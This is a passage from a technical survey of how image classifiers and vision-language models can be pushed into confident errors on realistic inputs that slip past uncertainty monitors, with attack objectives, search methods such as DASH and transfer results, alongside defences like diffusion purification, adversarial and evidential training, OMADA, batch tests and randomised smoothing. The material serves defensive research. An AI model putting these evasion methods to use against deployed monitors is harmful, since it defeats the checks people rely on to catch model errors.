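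The attacks also moved different distances. On the spheres, errors were on average 0.18 from the starting point, about 13% of the distance between two random points. In Squiggles, the most damaging attack moved only about 0.1% of the typical distance between two random codes, which is about 61. Larger moves in Squiggles did less harm, partly because they changed the true label. Moving any distance along a sphere leaves the label the same, so an attacker can search the whole sphere.

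Studies that don't recheck the label may count correct answers as errors. Kindermans and Staats could recompute the label, but nobody can do this automatically for photographs, and people seldom do it by hand. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed work on adversarial images that aren't limited to small pixel changes. They found that many papers don't evaluate image quality, while others use automated scores that predict human judgement poorly. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) addresses the problem in theory by studying linear classifiers on data labelled by a known rule, which makes it possible to count only the attacks that leave the true label unchanged.

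Dimension is the hardest factor to assess. Gilmer and colleagues' search found errors in 100 dimensions, about 0.7 away on average, but none in the smaller spaces they tried. Their formula also allows errors to be farther away in lower dimensions. A classifier with a 1% error rate could keep its errors 0.42 away on average in 30 dimensions, four times as far as in 500. If the manifold of ImageNet photographs has between 25 and 40 dimensions, the geometry of spheres gives little reason to expect errors close to every photograph. But photographs don't lie on a sphere, and real classifiers make errors much closer to the data than geometry requires.

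Some adversarial inputs therefore lie on the manifold. The spheres and Squiggles show this, because in both cases the researchers knew the manifold and the true labels exactly. These results do not rule out the weaker claim that most errors found by ordinary pixel attacks lie off the manifold, and that a classifier with enough data can make far fewer errors on it. It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs, since no study has combined a realistic manifold with reliable labels.

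Even on Squiggles, the latent attack succeeds on about one image in 19, so an attacker who can choose the starting image needs only a few dozen attempts. Most of these errors lie near the true boundary, where a good classifier should be unsure, so an uncertainty monitor might reject them. Kindermans and Staats measured only whether the labels were right, and their attack didn't try to raise the network's confidence.

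## How confident a model can be made in an error on the manifold

To get past an uncertainty monitor, an attacker needs the model to make a confident error on the manifold. The ambiguous-looking errors on Squiggles may not be confident enough.

### Overconfidence at a single input

Let $p_c(x)$ be the model's probability for class $c$, $\hat y$ the label it predicts, and $P(\hat y\mid x)$ the true probability of that label for the input $x$. Overconfidence at $x$ is the stated confidence minus the true probability:

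$$o(x)=\max_c p_c(x)-P(\hat y\mid x)$$

The near-tie described earlier is an image that is a 5 with probability 0.51 and a 6 with probability 0.49. A classifier that answers 6 with confidence 0.50 is overconfident by only 0.01. If it answers 6 with confidence 0.99, it is overconfident by 0.50, and most monitors will accept the answer. If it answers 6 with confidence 0.99 for an unmistakable 5, it is overconfident by 0.99. This definition of overconfidence, like that of an on-manifold adversarial example, applies only to inputs that the data distribution could produce.

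A perfectly calibrated model can still be very overconfident on a few inputs, because calibration only requires overconfidence to average zero among all the inputs given the same confidence.

### Searching along the manifold

To look for such inputs, an attacker can reuse the encoder and decoder from the latent attack of Stutz and colleagues and change the objective. Starting from the latent code $z$ of a real input, the search varies the code by at most $\eta$ to make the model as confident as possible in whatever label it predicts:

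$$\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta}\;\max_c\;p_c\big(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)\big)$$

Someone then has to check the true label, because the search can raise the model's confidence without causing an error. If the model classifies a messy digit as a 7 with confidence 0.6, the easiest way to raise its confidence may be to draw a neater 7, which also raises the true probability that the digit is a 7.

Hardly any study has run exactly this search, and the closest examples were meant to explain a model's uncertainty, not to attack a monitor. *δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) minimised the predictive entropy of a Bayesian neural network within a fixed distance of an image's latent code, starting from the eight MNIST test digits with the most uncertain predictions. A larger distance limit gave lower entropy, and with small limits nearly all the solutions lay right at the limit, so the limit was restricting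 the search. With larger limits, the search could turn one digit into images that the network confidently assigned to different classes, such as 7 and 9. Nobody checked how people would read the new images, so the confident predictions may have been correct.

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) tested an earlier version of the search, which penalizes changes to the image instead of setting a fixed limit, against known label probabilities. They trained a generative model on real data, then treated it as the true source of both inputs and labels. They trained a Bayesian network on artificial data drawn from this model and ran the search on roughly the 20% of test inputs with the highest predicted uncertainty. They could then use the generative model to check whether the altered inputs were really less ambiguous. A combined score, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), measured how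 much true uncertainty or error the search removed for a given change to the input. On MNIST, the latent search scored 0.27 for true uncertainty and 0.26 for error, compared with 0.68 and 0.66 for a single gradient step on the pixels.

Raising confidence along the manifold therefore tended to make the digits clearer, much more than raising it through pixel changes did. This is encouraging for a monitor, but the combined score doesn't show how much overconfidence remained, and the search wasn't designed to find wrong answers.

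Antorán and colleagues also found that encoding and decoding an uncertain digit with a small generative model greatly lowered the network's entropy, without any search. The generator had smoothed away the features that made the digit hard to classify. Experiments on this kind of attack therefore need to compare their results with plain reconstructions of the same images.

Other latent attacks are designed mainly to produce a wrong label, and confidence is secondary. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) lets the attacker set a minimum margin between the logits of the wrong class and the right one, and penalises the distance moved in latent space. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) searches a bounded region of a diffusion model's latent space. Its attack made a ResNet-50 misclassify most of 1,179 generated images that the network had originally classified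 correctly, but it wasn't designed to make the errors confident.

### Confident errors in rendered scenes

The clearest evidence that confident errors exist on a known manifold comes from Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*. Their method searches the whole data distribution for inputs with a chosen confidence, instead of staying near one starting image. To find inputs that the model confidently assigns to class $i$, it draws latent codes with probability proportional to

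$$p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-p_i(\mathrm{dec}(z))\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first factor is larger for codes that are common in the data, and the second is larger when confidence is higher. With the paper's setting of $\sigma=0.05$, the second factor is 0.61 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.0003 at 0.80.

They applied this to CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. The program that draws the scenes replaces the decoder, so the manifold is known exactly. They removed the target class from the program so that any confident detection of it would be wrong. One scene contained only cylinders and cubes, but the classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained a sphere. When they deleted one small red cylinder, the probability fell to 0.1%. In a similar search for scenes wrongly classified as containing one cube, average confidence was 93%. Searches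 on handwritten digits and clothing gave averages of 98% and 97%, although those images came from learned generators and may be less realistic.

The ordinary test sets contained few confident errors, and most of those were labeling mistakes in the dataset. Finding the counterexamples took little computing power, since the researchers stopped each CLEVR search after 500 samples at 3.75 seconds each, or about half an hour on one graphics card. The method doesn't estimate how common such errors are, and it can't keep a particular scene mostly unchanged, which some attackers would need to do.

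### What calibration allows

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence of at least 0.99 on 90% of its inputs. At most 1% of its answers on those inputs can be wrong, so confident errors can make up as much as $0.9\times0.01=0.9\%$ of all inputs.

The distance theorem for spheres depends only on the size of a set, so it applies to confident errors as well as to errors in general. If confident errors cover 0.9% of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest one is at most about $2.37/22.4$, or 0.11. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. The table repeats the calculation for stricter confidence levels, again assuming that 90% of inputs reach them.

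| Minimum confidence | Largest possible share of confident errors | Largest average distance to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9% | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.09% | 0.14 |
| 0.9999 | 0.009% | 0.17 |

Making confident errors a hundred times rarer moves them less than 60% further away. An attacker who can search would barely notice the difference.

A perfectly calibrated classifier can make these errors, but it doesn't have to. For example, two classifiers might both give every input a confidence of exactly 0.99. For the first, every input is slightly ambiguous, and the predicted label always has a true probability of 0.99. Overconfidence is zero everywhere, so an attacker has no overconfident inputs to find. For the second, 99% of inputs certainly have the predicted label and 1% certainly don't. Overconfidence is $-0.01$ on the first group and 0.99 on the second, so its average is also zero. Both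 classifiers are perfectly calibrated, and a calibration test can't distinguish them.

The sphere is only an illustration. The limit, like the one on errors in general, is much looser in the few dozen dimensions that photographs may have, and real networks aren't perfectly calibrated.

### Ambiguous inputs made certain

If an image is equally likely to be a 7 or a 9, neither label should get a confidence above 0.5. A model that gives either label with confidence 0.99 is overconfident by 0.49, even if the label matches what the writer meant. An attacker who can find many such images doesn't need any image that the model clearly misclassifies. The monitor would accept the model's answers on all of them, and half of those answers would be wrong, although the stated confidence implies an error rate of 1%.

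Success rates for adversarial attacks can miss this problem because they compare the model's answer with one fixed label. An evaluation needs the probability of each label. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019), in *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*, estimated these probabilities with a second classifier that works on latent codes. They moved the code of a training image towards another class in small steps and decoded an image at each step. Many of these images mixed features of two or more classes, and the second classifier gave each one a probability for every class.

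Training image classifiers on these examples and probabilities as well as on ordinary data reduced calibration error on CIFAR-100 by a factor of up to 9.8 compared with standard training. This suggests that ordinary networks are too confident partly because they are trained on few ambiguous examples with suitably uncertain labels. The result doesn't directly measure overconfidence on ambiguous images, since the second classifier's probabilities can be wrong too.

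### Changes of class that the model ignores

An attacker can also change what an image shows without changing the model's answer. An answer that was correct then becomes wrong, and the model remains just as confident in it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls this weakness excessive invariance, meaning that the model fails to respond to a difference that matters.

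The demonstration uses two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The classifier ignores 10 coordinates and estimates a point's distance from the centre using the other 490. It classifies nearly 100% of random test points correctly, because the ignored coordinates usually contribute only about 2% of the squared distance. The attacker takes a point on the inner sphere and increases only the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. A typical point has to move about 0.70. The new point is on the manifold and belongs to the other class, but the classifier receives the same 490 numbers as before.

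No score computed from those numbers can reveal the change. Confidence and entropy stay exactly the same, and so does the disagreement within an ensemble if all its members ignore the same coordinates. A separate monitor that measured the ignored coordinates could detect an anomaly, because they now account for 42% of the squared distance.

A similar failure occurs with handwritten digits when a classifier first turns every pixel black or white. This step protects the classifier against small perturbations, but Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after this step, so the classifier must give both the same label with the same confidence.

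They also altered 100 test digits to resemble other digits and showed the results to 40 people. An attack apparently counted as successful if most people chose a new label. The first attack could change a few pixels by any amount (about 26 of the 784 on average), and it succeeded on 55% of the digits. The second could change every pixel by at most 0.3, and it succeeded on 21%. At least 70% of people agreed on a new digit in 48 cases for the first attack and 14 for the second. On the second attack's successful images, five of the six networks tested, including one without any defence, never agreed with people, and the sixth agreed 5% of the time. The networks kept giving the original label. The study didn't report their confidence, so a monitor might have caught some of these errors.

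*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) measured confidence on ordinary photographs. Its method gradually changes an image of one class towards an image of any other class, while keeping the model confident in the original label. Common networks stayed highly confident along the whole straight line between the starting image and the final one. Much of that line is probably off the manifold, because a mixture of two photographs looks like a double exposure. The final image resembles the second photograph but still gets the label of the first, so it is an ordinary adversarial example and may contain pixel changes that no camera would produce.

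### Unmodified photographs

ImageNet-A avoids the question of whether a generator stayed on the manifold, because it consists of unmodified photographs, chosen because a standard network misclassified them. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe natural changes in the data, like those in ImageNet-A, as the setting where deployed models are most exposed to confident errors. They point out that a network's last internal layer may describe an image with 768 numbers, while confidence is only one. Near any image, confidence responds to small changes in one direction and is almost unaffected by changes in the other 767. This is true of any single score, so it doesn't by itself show that confidence is a bad one. That depends on whether the changes it misses separate right answers from wrong ones.

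An attacker with a large pool of photographs can search it for images that the classifier already gets wrong with high confidence. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) measures the smallest perturbation that would change the classifier's label for each image. Among images that the classifier labels confidently, those that needed an unusually small perturbation were wrong more often than their confidence implied. The attacker uses the perturbation only to choose an image, and can then submit the unaltered original.

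Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, carried out a much larger search, on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They asked whether an image contained a particular object and looked for images where the model answered "Yes" although the object was absent. Their method varies the numerical encoding $C$ of the text prompt that guides a diffusion model. If $q(C)$ is the resulting image, the search solves

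$$\min_C\;\Big[-\log p_{\text{model}}\big(\text{Yes}\mid q(C)\big)-\log\big(1-p_{\text{det}}(q(C))\big)\Big]$$

The first term raises the model's confidence that the object is present. The second lowers the probability $p_{\text{det}}$ that a separate object detector assigns to the object, which stops the search from just generating an image that contains it. There is no limit on how far $C$ can move.

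Augustin and colleagues used generated images only to find real ones. For each object, they generated 50 images and retrieved the 20 most similar pictures to each from a collection of billions of web images. They kept the pictures that fooled the model and in which the detector found no object. They then retrieved 50 more neighbours of each remaining picture, applied the same tests, and grouped the results by similarity. For comparison, they ran the process with text prompts written by a language model instead of optimised images. The table gives the number of real images found for 380 objects.

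| Model | With text prompts | With optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna version | 162,400 | 252,000 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral version | 78,500 | 133,800 |

In total, they found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 groups. The optimised images led to 1.6 to 2.2 times as many errors as the text prompts, though part of the gain may come from searching with a picture instead of words. They also led to errors that people would be unlikely to guess. PaliGemma reported a leopard in photographs of beads, and the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs.

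The researchers checked ten images per object for PaliGemma by hand. The object was actually present in 5.2% and the answer was debatable in 7.8%, so about 87% were clear errors. They also built a test set from 1,341 images that had fooled two other models and been verified by two people. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "No" on 76.7% of them. Three open models did so on 41% to 60%, though they had scored about 95% or more on an older benchmark. Training PaliGemma on images from the search raised its accuracy on a balanced version of the new test from 56.4% to 68.0%, with small losses on some other tasks.

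These results show that errors on real images are plentiful and that a search guided by confidence can find them, but not how many would pass a strict monitor. An image counted as a success if the model answered "Yes", whether the probability of that answer was 0.51 or 0.99. The models also date from about 2024, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

### What the constraint costs the attacker

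Staying on the manifold leaves the attacker fewer directions to search. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats this as a disadvantage. A generator with $k$ latent variables produces images on a surface of at most $k$ dimensions. The paper's attack instead adds the difference between two generated images to the original photograph, which allows up to $2k$ dimensions. This partly relaxes the constraint, because the resulting image need not lie on the manifold.

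Theory also suggests that attacks are weaker when they must preserve the true label. For linear classifiers, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* finds that such attacks raise the error less than attacks without that condition. The overall pattern is the same for both kinds of attack, and it also holds when the inputs come from a simple latent-variable model.

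However, errors on the manifold may be more useful against a model that the attacker can't inspect. Different networks learn from similar natural images, so their decision boundaries may be more similar on the manifold than in the space around it. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* uses this idea to design perturbations on one network that also fool others. With a ResNet-50 as the known network, its method raised the average success rate of 16 combinations of existing attacks from 22.5% to 39.3% on 12 unseen networks.

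This is weaker evidence about the manifold than the title suggests. By default, the "anchoring" step only resizes the image before computing the gradient, which removes fine detail but doesn't place the image on a manifold. The attack then adds the perturbation to the original photograph without a final anchoring step. A second component, which chooses a better starting perturbation, contributed about as much as anchoring. With a basic PGD attack, the success rate was 15.2% without either component, 20.2% with anchoring alone, 20.0% with the better start alone and 28.6% with both. Replacing resizing with a diffusion model added another 4 to 5 percentage points in some cases, which fits the manifold explanation better. All of these figures count wrong labels, regardless of the model's confidence in them.

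The images from *DASH* are a cleaner test of transfer because they are real pictures with no perturbation. Images found by attacking one model also fooled others, at average rates from 11% for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for a model built on CLIP. Size made little difference, with 19% for the smaller version of Qwen2-VL and 18% for one about ten times larger. An attacker can therefore collect errors on a public model and try them on a private one. Monitors that rely on disagreement between models can also miss errors that the models share.

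## Defences for uncertainty monitors

Researchers designed most defences to counter small pixel changes, which usually push an image off the manifold. A defence that works well against these changes can still do nothing about confident errors on realistic images.

### Moving inputs back to the manifold

A purifier alters each input before the classifier sees it, with the aim of moving it back to the data manifold. An encoder and decoder can do this by reconstructing the image, but recent purifiers mostly use diffusion models. They first add random noise to the input $x$:

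$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The noise hides a small adversarial pattern, though too much noise also erases the object. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, which should restore only what real images contain, and the classifier labels the result.

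Suppose a perfect purifier replaced every input with the nearest point on the manifold. If an attacker changes a real photograph by at most $\epsilon$, the altered image is within $\epsilon$ of the manifold, so the purifier moves it by at most $\epsilon$ and the result is within $2\epsilon$ of the original. The purifier thus turns a pixel attack into an on-manifold attack of at most twice the size. But it doesn't change an input that is already on the manifold, so it can't correct the classifier's errors there or lower its confidence in them.

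Purification can also hide signs that an input is unfamiliar. A purifier trained on cats and dogs might make an image of an aeroplane look more like a pet, which the classifier would then label confidently. Antorán and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they reconstructed uncertain digits and the network's entropy fell. A monitor behind a purifier should also check how much the purifier changed the image.

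Real purifiers are hard to evaluate because they are random and take many steps. An attacker needs the gradient through all the steps, averaged over several random runs, and storing every step takes a lot of memory. Early evaluations approximated the gradient, which weakened the attack. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) instead saves only the intermediate images and the noise, then recomputes each step while working backwards. This gives the exact gradient, and the graphics memory needed doesn't grow with the number of steps.

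The attacks on CIFAR-10 purifiers could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent when its outputs are averaged over 50 purifications of each image. DiffAttack is an earlier attack that uses a substitute objective. An energy-based purifier takes noisy steps towards images to which its model assigns a higher probability.

| Purifier | No attack | DiffAttack | Exact gradient |
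|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 93.3 | 61.6 | 42.8 |
| Discrete diffusion | 92.9 | 67.7 | 35.3 |
| Energy-based | 85.7 | not given | 6.1 |

The original paper on the continuous purifier reported 70.6% accuracy under attack, using approximate gradients. Du and colleagues warn that evaluations can also err in the other direction, overstating an attack if they count an image as broken the first time a random run misclassifies it.

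Other recent papers also describe the difficulty of testing purifiers against attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a purifier's randomness may hide useful gradients from an attacker and so give a false sense of security. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and uses a 200-step attack averaged over 20 random runs instead. *NADD* (2026) tests its purifier on only 512 images because attacks on it take so much computation.

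*Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. The test ran for two days on two A100 chips, at 16 images per chip per day, so it covered about 64 images. Part of the drop may come from the purifier's own randomness, which sometimes caused errors on images that the classifier otherwise got right.

All of these figures are accuracies, so they don't show how many of the errors an uncertainty monitor would have rejected.

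### Whether adversarial training protects uncertainty

Galil and El-Yaniv found that adversarial training does little to protect uncertainty estimates against ACE. But in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) conclude that adversarial training protects these estimates well enough that no special defence is needed.

Their theory covers two classes, A and B. Let $z$ be the true probability of A for some input and $a$ the probability that the network gives it. Suppose an attacker can move $a$ by up to $\beta$ in either direction. Adversarial training then minimises

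$$-z\log(a-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-a-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a=z-\beta(2z-1)$, which is always at least as close to one half as $z$. If $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the network gives A a probability of 0.74, and its entropy is 0.57 nats instead of 0.33. Ledda and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants low entropy must therefore start further from that goal.

However, the theorem describes the network before the attack. Under the same assumptions, the attacker can add $\beta$, which brings the probability to $z+2\beta(1-z)$, or 0.94 in this example. The true probability is 0.9, so the attacked network is overconfident. For a completely ambiguous input, with $z=0.5$, the formula gives $a=0.5$ and the attacker can raise it to 0.7. The lower starting confidence doesn't help there, although adversarial training still helps if it makes $\beta$ smaller.

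The experiments used 23 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained models. For each image, a 150-step attack found the lowest and highest entropy it could reach, and the researchers averaged the difference across images. Pixel values could change by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Excluding one network with unreliable gradients, the average difference ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats on CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 nats on ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91.

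Before any attack, 21 of the 23 networks were underconfident on average, as the theory predicts. After an attack that raised confidence in every answer, only nine were overconfident on average. But underconfidence on some images can cancel overconfidence on others in this average, so a network may not count as overconfident even when its confidence in wrong answers is far too high.

Underconfidence can also make a network look more secure than it is. Temperature scaling with a large constant makes any network underconfident and shrinks the range of entropies that an attacker can reach, but with two classes it doesn't change the ranking that a monitor relies on. One ResNet-18 had the smallest reliable range in the CIFAR-10 results, but its average confidence was only about 0.47, even though it classified about 86% of images correctly. Some of its apparent robustness may just come from the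 narrower range of entropies that underconfidence produces.

Ledda and colleagues also tested whether networks still rank unfamiliar images as more uncertain than ordinary ones under attack. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes, and attacked only the unfamiliar images to lower their entropy. For six adversarially trained networks, the AUC for separating the two groups was between 0.82 and 0.84 before the attack. Afterwards, it was between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of them and 0.35, worse than guessing, for the sixth. The threshold was then set to accept 95% of ordinary images. Of the other five networks, the one with the highest AUC before the attack accepted 57% of the unfamiliar images before the attack and 73% after it. The sixth accepted 70% before and all of them after.

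The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to measure. Ledda and colleagues mainly measured how far an attacker can move the entropy, while Galil and El-Yaniv measured whether confidence still ranks correct answers above wrong ones. An attacker can swap the ranking of two answers whenever their reachable ranges overlap, even if both ranges are fairly narrow. ACE does this by moving both answers at once. The size of the attacks doesn't explain the difference, because the limit of 4/255 on ImageNet is about three times the largest white-box limit that Galil and El-Yaniv used. The most direct test would be to run ACE on the same 23 networks and compare their risk-coverage curves.

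Adversarial training probably makes confidence harder to change with small pixel changes. It helps much less on the manifold, where an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost most of its accuracy under Xiao and colleagues' latent attack.

### Training the uncertainty score directly

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* proposes evidential adversarial training, which makes the uncertainty estimate part of the training objective. The network gives each class $c$ a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$. Adding 1 gives $\alpha_c=e_c+1$, and the class probability is

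$$\bar\pi_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{S},\qquad S=\sum_k\alpha_k$$

With three classes and no evidence, each class gets a probability of one third. With 8 units of evidence for the first class and none for the others, the probabilities are 9/11, 1/11 and 1/11. The values $\alpha_c$ define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and a larger $S$ makes it more concentrated.

During training, an attack searches for the small perturbation that changes the values $\log\alpha_c$ the most. The network then learns to fit the original labels while keeping this change small. If no $\log\alpha_c$ changes by more than $\rho$, no class probability can change by a factor of more than $e^{2\rho}$, which also limits how far entropy can fall. The same bound holds for the logits of any softmax classifier. However, nothing guarantees that $\rho$ will be small on new inputs.

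The benchmark compared this method with earlier kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its main measure is the share of all images that the monitor accepts and the model gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. If a model's error rate is $e$, random ranking gives $e/2$ and perfect ranking gives $e^2/2$. The table shows results, in per cent, for one type of data augmentation. The "perfect ranking" column is calculated from the accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT are newer methods that train a network to give similar outputs for original and altered images.

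| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accepted errors, AutoAttack | Perfect ranking | Accepted errors, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 84.4 | 52.1 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| TRADES-AWP | 85.4 | 56.4 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| IKL-AT | 82.7 | 55.9 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 14.1 |
| Evidential | 87.4 | 56.5 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Evidential training had the fewest accepted errors under both attacks. But standard adversarial training came closest to a perfect ranking under AutoAttack, with a gap of 0.7 points compared with about 1 for the evidential network. The evidential network therefore accepted fewer errors than the standard method because it made fewer, even though it was no better at recognising them. The two newer methods were more accurate than the standard method under attack, but they ranked their errors less well than both the standard method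 and the evidential network.

The last column shows why these results may overstate how well a monitor would work. AutoAttack causes more misclassifications than PGD, yet PGD led to more accepted errors. This is likely because AutoAttack normally leaves an image unaltered if it can't change the label, and its successful attacks can stop just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, while PGD keeps altering the image after the label changes. Neither attack was designed to raise the model's confidence in its errors, so an attack aimed at the monitor could do more harm than either.

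Even these attacks made strict monitoring impractical. In a test with another type of augmentation, a monitor that kept the risk of error at 5% under AutoAttack could accept only 26% of images with TRADES-AWP, 23% with IKL-AT and 18% with a third recent method. Evidential training let the monitor accept a larger share. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, its accuracy under attack was only slightly higher than IKL-AT's, at 19.0% compared with 18.5%.

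### Training on ambiguous images

OMADA, a method from Patel and colleagues, is one of the few defences that deal directly with the manifold. It generates images along latent paths between classes, labels each with a probability for every class, and adds them to the training data. A path takes up to 1,000 small gradient steps, with no limit on the total distance. The objective penalises passing through a third class, so the path tends to go around the other clusters of latent codes, through the regions where classes meet. Each training batch is half generated images and half real ones.

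The table shows results for two networks on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is computed using bins with equal numbers of images. In the "hard labels" version, each generated image keeps only its most probable label.

| Network | Training | Calibration error | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 0.032 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet | OMADA | 0.014 | 94.5 |
| DenseNet | OMADA, hard labels | 0.006 | 93.7 |
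| WideResNet | Ordinary | 0.034 | 91.6 |
| WideResNet | OMADA | 0.021 | 95.8 |
| WideResNet | OMADA, hard labels | 0.017 | 95.2 |

Both versions improved calibration, and surprisingly the hard labels improved it more. The ambiguous images may therefore matter more for calibration than their divided labels, although the divided labels gave higher accuracy. The ordinary networks are a weak comparison because they trained without cropped or mirrored images, but OMADA also had the lowest calibration error when every method used these augmentations.

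OMADA also helped detect some unfamiliar inputs. On the WideResNet, a version that favours the most ambiguous images separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 0.98, up from about 0.90. None of these tests included an attack, so the better uncertainty estimates on ordinary data don't show that OMADA can resist someone searching for overconfident errors.

Adversarial training on pixels can't replace this. It labels a slightly altered 7 as a 7 and trains the network to give the same answer throughout a small region around the original. It never includes a shape halfway between a 7 and a 9 with a label that splits the probability between the two. If the region is large enough to contain such shapes, the network learns the wrong answer for them, which can produce the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues studied.

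Blending pixels is also a poor substitute. Mixup averages two training images and their labels. Patel and colleagues show a blend of a 5 and a 2 that looks like an 8, although Mixup gives the label 8 a probability of zero. OMADA's encoder places the same blend among the eights.

### Testing a batch of inputs

A monitor can also check many inputs together for signs of attack. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones, using features from the classifier's last internal layer. They assume that attacks move inputs off the manifold and leave them close to decision boundaries.

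The method combines two measurements. The first is the spread of the features $f(x)$ within a set:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),f(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),f(x'))\big]$$

where $\ell$ measures similarity and $x$ and $x'$ are separate inputs from the same set. With the similarity function used in the experiments, the first term is always 1, so $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. The test looks at the squared difference between the spread of the batch and that of the reference set. The second measurement adds random noise to each input many times and records how its features vary. Inputs near a decision boundary should react differently from ordinary ones.

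To set the alarm threshold, the program pools the batch and the reference set, repeatedly splits the pool at random, and recalculates the combined score for each split. It raises an alarm if the original score is higher than about 95% of the recalculated scores. If the batch comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

The next table gives the share of attacked batches that the test detected. Each batch had 50 images, all of them attacked.

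| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| PGD | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| AutoAttack | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures are for ResNets. On a vision transformer, the test detected every batch even at 1/255. But ACE considerably damaged a ResNet50's ranking at about an eighth of that limit, so attacks on confidence may work at sizes too small for this test to detect reliably. They may also be harder to detect at the same size, since raising confidence usually moves an input away from the decision boundary.

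Zhou and colleagues also designed an attack that tries to change the labels while keeping the test's score low. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the detection rate from 100% to 82% for batches of 10, but the test still detected every batch of 30 or more. With the spread measurement alone, detection fell from 100% to 19% for batches of 10, so the noise measurement accounts for much of the test's resistance to the attack.

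An attacker can evade the test more easily by attacking fewer images in each batch. The test flagged 35% of batches in which 10 of the 50 images were attacked, compared with 4% of entirely clean batches. A single attacked image among 49 clean ones would be nearly undetectable. The test also can't be used on one image alone, because spread is an average over pairs. Its guarantee limits false alarms on clean batches but doesn't ensure that any particular attack will be detected.

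In principle, a batch test can detect some attacks that stay on the data manifold. For example, a stream of letters all rotated by 89 degrees could noticeably change the spread of the features. However, harmless changes in the data can also trigger the test, and an attacker who needs only one realistic image to pass the monitor can hide it among ordinary traffic.

### Certified limits on confidence

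The defences so far rely on experiments, which a better attack can overturn. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and averages the model's probabilities. If $g_c(x)$ is the resulting average for class $c$, any perturbation $\delta$ satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(g_c(x+\delta)\big)\le\Phi^{-1}\big(g_c(x)\big)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

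where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for every possible attack, however clever. The reason is that noise around the original and noise around the altered image overlap heavily, so no function of the noisy images can have very different averages in the two cases.

Suppose $\sigma=0.25$ and the model gives a wrong answer with a smoothed confidence of 0.60. A change with a Euclidean norm of 0.25 can raise this confidence to at most 0.895. To exceed a threshold of 0.95, the attacker needs a change with a norm of at least 0.35. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size alters each value by about 1.6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

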